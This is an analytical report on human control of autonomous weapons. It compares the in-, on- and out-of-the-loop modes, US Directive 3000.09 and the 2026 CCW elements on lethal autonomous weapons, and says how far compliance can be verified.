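# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous weapons: what the standard requires and whether it can be verified

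## The three modes of human control and how to tell them apart

Under human-in-the-loop control, a weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target or the attack. Older documents call this man-in-the-loop control. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no person able or expected to intervene. Many governments say that a human will always decide when a weapon kills, and most listeners take this as a promise to keep a human in the loop.

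Checking a promise of human control requires establishing which mode was in force during a given attack. Real weapons fit the definitions poorly because the mode often depends on a software setting, a standing order or a radio link that nobody outside the unit can see.

### From finding a target to striking it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. A person or machine searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, tracks it, selects it as a target, fires at it and assesses the result. Under favourable conditions, machines have been able to do all this for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, first went aboard a ship in 1980. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the US Navy as saying that the gun does everything from the search to the assessment of the kill on its own.

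Most definitions of an autonomous weapon system depend on two functions, selecting a particular target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system does both without further action by a human operator. A drone that takes off, navigates and searches without help does not count as autonomous if a person selects the target. The characterization that governments are discussing in Geneva uses the same two functions. An autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. Such a weapon is troubling because its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in an account of the Geneva talks.

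Software can also find, rank or recommend targets without being part of any weapon. Such software is usually called a decision-support system, and it leaves the attack to people.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, however automated. The duty of distinction requires the attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target beforehand and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

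These duties bind states and people, so a weapon cannot breach them. If a drone hits a bus, the legal inquiry is about what the people who sent it knew, what they checked, and whether they could still have stopped it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, likewise requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to act with care and within the law of war.

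Whether people can fulfill these duties when a machine selects the targets is disputed. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that they cannot, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy requires understanding another person's intentions. The US government argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated identification, selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, summarizes that paper. The American case is strongest for targets with a distinctive physical signature, such as a missile in flight, and weakest when a person's status as a lawful target depends on what they are about to do.

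### The three terms and their American equivalents

*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on 19 November 2012, set out the three loop terms in their now familiar form. It treated the categories as already in use, saying that robotic weapons "are often divided into three categories", and quoted the US Air Force, which expected that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The vocabulary was at least partly military before campaigners adopted it.

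Two days later the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which used its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms, and the Congressional Research Service still matches them in much the same way.

| Mode | What has to happen before the weapon attacks | American category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
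| Human in the loop | A person approves the target or the attack | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Reaper drone |
| Human on the loop | Nothing, but a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Phalanx gun |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing after activation | Autonomous weapon system without a supervisor | Harpy loitering munition |

The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft that surveys the ground and helps identify targets, sometimes with its crew on the other side of the world. It releases a weapon when a person gives the command. The Phalanx can fire on an approaching missile at 3,000 rounds a minute or more while its crew watches. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then destroys itself in hitting it, without a person approving that particular target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s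 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the American definition. That seems too cautious, because the definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, as the Harpy does.

A simple way to tell the modes apart is to ask what the weapon would do if its operator fell asleep. The human is in the loop if the weapon would hold its fire, and on the loop or out of it if the weapon would fire anyway. The test is useful because descriptions of the same weapon often conflict. The C-RAM is a land version of the Phalanx that the United States first deployed in Iraq in 2005 against rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication describes an operator who certifies each target, which would put the human in the loop. The writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes an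 operator who "really only exercises veto power", which would put the human on the loop. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to its operator and waits for a command to fire. That is in-the-loop control by this test, yet the 2013 review grouped Iron Dome with the Phalanx as a counterpart of the supervised, or on-the-loop, category.

In US Directive 3000.09, "autonomous" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so a state that follows American usage and admits to having autonomous weapons may mean supervised ones, such as the guns on its ships. The Congressional Research Service blurs this when it equates the directive's definition with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, which the directive's glossary expressly includes.

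Human Rights Watch defines "fully autonomous weapons" differently. It includes weapons whose human supervision is so limited that it makes no difference, but excludes the Phalanx, which it calls automatic. It takes the distinction between automatic and autonomous from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who says an automatic robot runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous one works in an open and unstructured environment. Under this definition, the organization could write in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although the Harpy was by then some twenty years old. The American categories are based on the operator's role and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, take no account of the weapon's sophistication. The operator's role is a better basis for judging an attack, because one can at least hope to find out what the operator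 did.

The definition has barely changed since 2012. The original text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The January 2023 edition uses only "operator", but defines an operator as a person. The directive may soon change further. Just Security reports that a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

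### What the person approves, when, and whether it can be taken back

Asking exactly what a person approved is more useful than asking whether there was a human in the loop, because almost every attack involves a human at some point.

The narrowest approval covers one object, such as a particular truck on a particular road. A wider approval covers a group, which the American definition of semi-autonomous weapons allows. These weapons may engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. An even wider approval covers a class, such as any tank of a certain model. The glossary does not count a general class or a specific type of target as a specific target group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even though a human chose the model, signed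 the order and launched the weapon.

The glossary explicitly excludes very broad categories such as any armoured vehicle, though Just Security says only that the Pentagon's examples "could suggest" this. Just Security does find a real gap in what happens to a group over time. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

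The answer ought to depend on whether the drones can recognize those particular tanks. If they can, they are still carrying out the operator's selection. If they can only recognize tanks in general, they are searching an area for a type of target, which the glossary excludes. The attack would then have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous without anyone changing a setting.

People already use drones, or at least describe using them, by approving a class of target or an area. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio warfare specialist known as Flash, said in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that an operator can give an AI-driven drone a direction, show it what a warehouse looks like, and have it attack the first one it finds. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator who guides a drone to the target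 area and leaves it to search for and identify the target by itself. The same expert doubted that operators could safely hand over more than that, because an error may occur during a 200-kilometre flight and the drone could end up threatening civilians or its own side.

In both descriptions, a minister could truthfully say that a person made a decision, but the decision was about a type of building or an area. No one looked at the specific warehouse the drone hit to check whether it held shells or flour.

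The timing of the approval also matters because what a person knew at that moment becomes outdated, and it does so sooner when the scene changes quickly. For example, the directive counts a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous. The missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on in flight and homes in on what it detects, but it cannot distinguish the object the operator had in mind from others. The category therefore depends on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Whether the human selected what the missile hits thus depends on a forecast made before launch. If a civilian lorry has driven into the field of view by the time the seeker switches on, the engagement will still be recorded as semi-autonomous.

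A human in the loop often cannot withdraw an approval, although people tend to assume otherwise. The Congressional Research Service lists "fire and forget" missiles among in-the-loop weapons, but the operator has no further role after firing one. The legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be mistaken must therefore be met before launch.

In on-the-loop control, the operator's only control is the power to stop the weapon. If the radio link breaks, a supervised weapon therefore becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon, unless its designers have made it stop firing when it loses the link. An in-the-loop weapon that is waiting for approval keeps waiting, but one that already has approval may continue towards the target, and the operator can no longer stop it.

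### How long a supervisor has

Since supervision consists in being able to stop the weapon in time, one can work out how much of it a supervisor really has. Take an invented case. A ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second. It will arrive in 24,000 ÷ 800 = 30 seconds. The defensive system needs 8 seconds to classify the object, and before that the supervisor has nothing to judge. The interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the missile, so it must leave at least 12 seconds before impact. What remains for a veto is

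30 − 8 − 12 = 10 seconds.

If three missiles arrive together, the supervisor has about 3 seconds for each. This estimate is generous because it assumes the supervisor divides attention evenly and loses no time switching between tracks.

The time the supervisor has for a veto depends heavily on the detection distance, because classification and interception take 20 seconds at any distance. A missile detected at 48 kilometres takes 60 seconds to arrive, which leaves the supervisor 40. At 12 kilometres it takes 15 seconds, which is 5 seconds too few for the interception and leaves no time for a veto, though the system would still be called "operator-supervised". To defend the ship at that range, the designers would have to make the system faster, and the first 5 seconds they saved would be needed for the interception before the supervisor gained any time.

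Real systems fall at the short end of this range. Human Rights Watch describes the German NBS Mantis, which can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, while the operator "only has to monitor" the process. Its sources left unclear whether the operator can override the system. Singer wrote that a C-RAM operator has half a second to veto, and that few would want to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. This may be tolerable when the target is a mortar shell over a military base rather than a person, though even a successful interception can shower civilians with fragments. The American definition of a supervised weapon requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A system that gives the operator half a second meets this requirement only if that is enough time to notice a mistake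 and act on it, which one would want to see demonstrated.

### Weapons that can change mode

South Korea installed a sentry robot, the SGR-1, along the border with the North for testing in 2010. It detects people by heat and motion, at up to two miles in daylight, and alerts a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person and decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the robot could not fire without a human command. But the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that it also had an automatic mode, in which it could make the decision itself. Whether the SGR-1 was an in-the-loop weapon therefore depended on its setting.

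Directive 3000.09 classifies such weapons by the most autonomous mode that anyone intends to use. A weapon counts as purely semi-autonomous, and avoids the special review for autonomous weapons, only if it has no mode in which it is meant to function autonomously. That makes sense for officials deciding whether to buy a weapon, but an investigator of a particular strike needs to know which mode was on at the time, and neither the hardware nor the model name will show it. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Ukrainian firms are developing target recognition and guidance for the final approach as separate software that works across many platforms, so two drones whose wreckage looks identical may have flown under different modes of control.

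Weapons are even harder to classify when they can act alone but their owners have decided not to let them. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which is in-the-loop control. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act on its own.

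The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. If the reports are right, a drone like the Altius meets both definitions, and the directive then classifies it by its intended purpose rather than its capability. That purpose is set out in orders and manuals, which the owner can rewrite quickly and outsiders may never see, so an assurance that such a drone always has a human in the loop is an assurance about how its owner will use it.

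It is also hard to tell which mode of control was used in actual strikes. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between the operator and the drone. Some analysts took this to be a fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Both may be right, because the drone may not have been used in Libya the way STM intended. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, although this account comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

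### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack themselves

The most common hard case today is terminal homing, in which a person picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch alone. It is a response to jamming by Russian and Ukrainian forces, who both try to cut the radio links to each other's drones. A drone that doesn't need a link for the final approach is much harder to stop.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot steered it by hand towards a car that an employee was driving. He selected the car on his monitor, and a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. An onboard computer, which can steer the drone for the last 500 metres, kept it on course using a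 neural network trained on hours of combat footage.

Under the American definitions, a weapon that guides itself over the last 500 metres to a target its operator has selected is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. The glossary explicitly permits terminal guidance towards a selected target as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. The operator approves a single object, and at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres per hour the weapon reaches it 18 seconds later. The operator therefore delegates far less than when sending a drone out to find a warehouse.

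This mode still has weak points. If a child appears beside the car, the pilot may be unable to withdraw approval because jamming has cut the link. Experts interviewed by UNN also describe drones that can find their target again after losing it. If a car passes behind some trees and a similar car comes out on the other side, software that locks on to the second car has selected a target the pilot didn't approve. The company stresses its safeguards and says that humans select the target. But its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the underlying technology makes it possible to navigate, choose a target or fly towards it autonomously. Later in the same interview, he said that drones that decide on their own targets were still some years away.

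The public record on the Hornet is contradictory. The Hornet is a loitering munition from Perennial Autonomy with a range of more than 200 kilometres. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornets within three months, and that the drone has an AI-enabled optical system to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, goes further. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, he says that the Hornet's guidance allows it to select its target independently, even without a connection.

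Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier and former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a drone regiment, describes the Hornet differently. He told Business Insider that it has a "target lock", which lets the drone complete its attack if it loses contact with the operator. The two are connected through an onboard Starlink satellite terminal, but steep dives and sharp turns can break the connection. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of that report, he added that all the systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the control loop "to a considerable extent".

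Zhluktenko is closer to the weapon, but he also serves in the army that uses it, and his qualification leaves room for exceptions. Barros is an outside observer. Both accounts could be true if the drone has both abilities. In ten thousand launches, humans could have selected every target, none, or a share that varies from unit to unit. Video of a strike would not settle the question either, because a convoy looks the same from above whether an operator or a program picked the second truck.

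### When the machine only advises

Decision-support systems seem to be among the safest because the software doesn't fire weapons and a person formally approves every attack. Each attack therefore has a human in the loop, which the sleeping-operator test confirms.

Yet the modes were made for weapons, and they fit such software poorly. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find potential targets, cue them to the operator and rank those the operator has selected, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. The Pentagon's rules for autonomy in weapons cover these functions when they are part of a weapon, but appear not to cover them when they run on a headquarters computer that passes a list of targets to several units, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. Just Security observes that in the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on steps before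 and after a weapon is fired. It also cites the American company Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare", meaning AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories these systems belong to.

The difficulty is with the word "select", because the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. Suppose a program goes through the intercepted calls and drone footage of a whole city, identifies sixty buildings and ranks them, and an officer approves the list. The officer has formally selected sixty targets, but the program identified them, and the officer never saw the thousands of buildings it left out. If the officer opened each file and removed nine buildings, the approval changed the attack, but if the officer approved the whole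 list with one keypress, the attack is the same as it would have been without a human in the loop.

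## What the international draft rules require

No treaty yet specifies how much a person must do before an autonomous weapon attacks. The most that governments have agreed on is the 2026 elements, a non-binding text they adopted by consensus in Geneva in September 2026. The elements do not require a person to approve every strike, so a government that promises this goes beyond them.

### The Convention and its expert group

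The elements come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. States regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to it. The Convention has 128 parties, and the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that, unlike some other weapons treaties, it includes all the major military powers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. This ability to block is probably why the major powers are willing to discuss autonomous weapons there.

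Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker, which allowed governments that oppose a treaty to help write it.

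The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote and repeatedly revised a "rolling text". The earliest version listed in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, dates from 26 November 2024. The Chair told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the group had spent 30 days in formal session over three years. He gave the date of adoption as Friday 4 September 2026, but it was actually the early hours of 5 September, because he had proposed on the last evening that delegates stop the clock.

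UNODA lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The quotations below come from an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Paragraph numbers changed between versions. For example, the clause on changing a weapon's mission is III.7(C) in the December draft and 36(d) in a statement Turkey made on the last day.

### Which weapons the elements cover

The December draft characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, together with the technology built into it, can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Identification is an addition to the two usual functions, selection and engagement. A weapon still qualifies if an operator has set the target's parameters beforehand.

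Delegates argued for a long time over the word "lethal". Brazil, New Zealand, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary because IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The Chair kept the word but added a paragraph under which a system used only to injure people or destroy objects can still be a lethal autonomous weapon.

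On the last day, a few hours before adoption, the Chair put his understanding of the characterization on record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. He also said that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals based on those and not adopted them. The American directive, by contrast, relies on intended use. If a drone such as the Altius can indeed attack by itself, it would fall under the elements regardless of the operating instructions in its manual.

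The Chair also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase added to the paragraph since December, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the weapon selects which objects in that category to attack, the characterization covers the weapon. The American glossary makes almost the same distinction between one formation of tanks and any tank of a certain model.

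It is less clear how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a drone can hunt for any tank, but today its crew has sent it against one formation. The drone can choose its own target, which brings it under the elements, but the crew has determined the group, which seems to exclude it. The Chair remarked that the characterization includes any system with the capability, whenever someone uses it, which favours including the drone. No delegation contradicted him in that session. But his explanation is not part of the text, so a government that dislikes it can object later.

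The characterization excludes weapons that can fire only after a person has approved the target. The elements therefore govern weapons that can fire without that approval, and a duty to approve every target would forbid using them in the mode that brings them under the text.

Decision-support software does not itself engage targets, so the elements do not cover it either, unless it is built into a weapon that attacks by itself. An officer who approves the software's whole list of targets without reading it may well breach IHL, but the elements do not apply to that attack.

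### What a state would have to do

The central provision of the December draft is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Campaigners had long demanded "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" is a weaker requirement, since the right amount of control may differ between a gun on a warship and a drone over a town. The draft does not define the phrase, but it gives a non-exhaustive list of measures that states "should" take.

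The phrase seems to have changed by the end. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On 1 September Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", in a statement Human Rights Watch published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). But Turkey spoke of "control and human judgment" on the last day, and the Chair apparently did the same a week later. If the adopted report uses that word order, a government could argue that control need not be human, and that a geographical limit in the weapon's software is enough.

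In a hypothetical example of how the measures would work in practice, a commander releases 20 armed drones to find and attack military trucks across 400 square kilometres over four hours. Nobody will look at any truck before a drone hits it.

**A responsible chain of command.** Under the draft rules, states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, and a human should assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. For the invented order, the state would have to name the officer accountable for the release, and that officer or a legal adviser would have to judge beforehand whether the attack as a whole is lawful. They would need to know what other traffic uses those roads and how well the software distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. The draft allows them to make that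 judgment once for all 20 drones.

**Limits on the operation.** States should make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This is the most concrete of the measures, and simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose 500 civilian lorries pass through the area in four hours, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a military truck. The commander should then expect

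500 × 1/100 = 5 false targets.

Halving the area reduces this to 2.5 if the traffic is evenly spread, and halving the time as well reduces it to about 1.25. A cap on engagements doesn't change the error rate, but it limits the damage, because 20 permitted strikes can hit at most 20 wrong vehicles, however badly the software fails.

The draft gives no figure for any of these limits. An order for 1,000 engagements over a month also has limits, so a critic would have to show that no one could adequately anticipate its effects. A commander also cannot estimate the number of errors without knowing the error rate under realistic conditions, so this measure is worth little without honest testing.

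The weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. In the example, the state would have to lock the area, the time and the target type before launch, and prevent the software from learning to classify more kinds of vehicle as trucks. The word "significantly" is hard to apply, because if a drone follows a truck 200 metres over the boundary, reasonable people could disagree about whether that change is significant.

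The Chair says his revised draft uses "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" are ambiguous (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript of the 3 September session). Lawyers are more familiar with "material", but someone still has to decide what is material.

**Means of deactivation.** States should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "and/or", either capability is enough. A drone with no radio link complies if a timer disables it after four hours. A weapon can therefore comply with a human supervising it on the loop or with a human out of the loop. Where a state relies on a supervisor, "timely" raises the problem of the ten-second veto, and the December draft sets no minimum time.

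The commander in the example can meet all four measures with one well-prepared decision before launch. The measures would rule out releasing drones over a city with no end time and no idea of the error rate, but they apply to the operation as a whole and don't require anyone to approve individual strikes.

To support these measures, under the December draft, states should also review new weapons for legality, and repeat the review after changes that significantly affect how the weapons find and engage targets. States should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train the operators, provide interfaces that people can understand, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

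The outright prohibitions are stricter in form, though they add little to existing law. They cover attacks on civilians, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with IHL, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The last prohibition is the most useful to an investigator, who can ask the state what effects it anticipated and on what evidence.

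### What delegates removed

The adopted report is weaker than the draft in several places. Some of the wording that delegates struck out was added only in 2026, so the December draft was not the strongest version in every respect.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from it | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September 2026 |
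| Restriction to military objects | One of the human-control measures | Gone by July 2026 |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them, within the chain of command | Absent from the adopted report |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Absent from the adopted report |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Narrowed to IHL |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of the four terms | In the draft by July 2026, absent from the adopted report |

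The Chair said he made the first deletion because some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, and "should" would have weakened existing obligations. He removed the whole paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text.

The other late cuts are known chiefly from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria, which also wants a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but did not name the delegations. The timing is consistent with these accounts. On 3 September the draft still contained the paragraph on predictability and the related terms. The Chair had added explanations to it because some delegations objected that the terms have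 no agreed meaning in IHL. Switzerland called that draft a minimum and warned that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package. Delegates made further deletions within two days, and Switzerland did not block the result.

Some of these losses matter more than others. "Due regard for ethical considerations" would have been hard to enforce anyway. Predictability should survive in part. Human Rights Watch confirms that the report still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, and a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly aim it lawfully. Nothing similar replaces traceability, which matters to anyone who later has to inspect a state's conduct. Removing "design and development" shifts attention to the moment of use, when it is too late to build in a better interface or a working off switch.

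### How governments read the result

Turkey gave the fullest statement of the narrow reading. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. In its reading, the references to "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also read the clause on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a human has authorized, for example to navigate or protect itself. It added that nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data.

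Turkey is right about constant control, as the measures show. Its claim that the text adds nothing to IHL is true of the elements' legal force but less convincing about their content. IHL requires feasible precautions, but it has no list that includes considering the number of engagements or preventing the software from learning in flight. A government that has joined a consensus on such a list will find it harder to say later that nobody knew what precautions to take.

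The United States objects to any fixed threshold. In a summary for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report its argument that IHL already demands human judgment where it matters, that rigid standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a much weaker one against the December draft, which called for "context-appropriate" control and let states set their own limits. Mako and Al-Thani are themselves uneasy about flexibility, and warn that without stronger safeguards the American standard may become "more formal than substantive".

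Russia reached a similar position through different reasoning. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with IHL, that states should decide the forms and methods of that control themselves, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state alone decides what the standard requires of it, an outsider could hardly ever show that the state had broken it.

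The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes IHL, wants to restrict what autonomous weapons may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

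Both proposals are based on the idea that a target's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of getting this wrong. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. A tank's status changes far less often, if at all. The ICRC also fears that autonomous anti-personnel weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

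The ICRC's proposals would also allow a weapon to attack a tank that no person had approved. Their practical advantage is that an inspector could look for a human target profile in a weapon's software, which would hold no such evidence of "appropriate" judgment. Their disadvantage is that they would forbid a whole class of weapons that armies may want. Neither proposal is in the July draft that the ICRC was trying to amend.

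The states that want a treaty argue that voluntary language will not restrain anyone. Austria argued that without legal clarity each government will develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the application of international law. It added that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Support for this position has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that in September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the Convention. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the Convention's 128 parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to produce a consensus.

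### The mandate of November 2026

The elements then went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The group had recommended that the conference endorse them and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Human Rights Watch's statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), went further and called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

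Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the same task "elaborate". Early on 21 November the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years, until 2028, to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature. A binding protocol remains possible. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Nakamitsu calls the agreement a "significant achievement" but recalls that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

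The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a vote in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. It said 163 states had backed a resolution there in October with a call "to negotiate an instrument". That is more states than belong to the Convention, but the Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, and they do not oblige states to conclude a treaty. The ICRC's description also omits the word "binding", so the 163 states cannot all be counted as supporters of a binding treaty.

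The new mandate adds no restrictions. Until the parties agree on an instrument, a commander who releases autonomous weapons must comply with IHL and any rules the commander's government has made.

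## What national rules require

Each government decides how much a person must do before a weapon attacks, and the United States has published its rules in unusual detail. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### What the directive demands of a weapon and its crew

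The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It never defines that phrase, but several more specific requirements give it some content. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, show the weapon's status, and provide a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.

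The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and analyse any unanticipated behaviour. After a change to the software, they must check that its safety features still work. Once the weapon is in service, they must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

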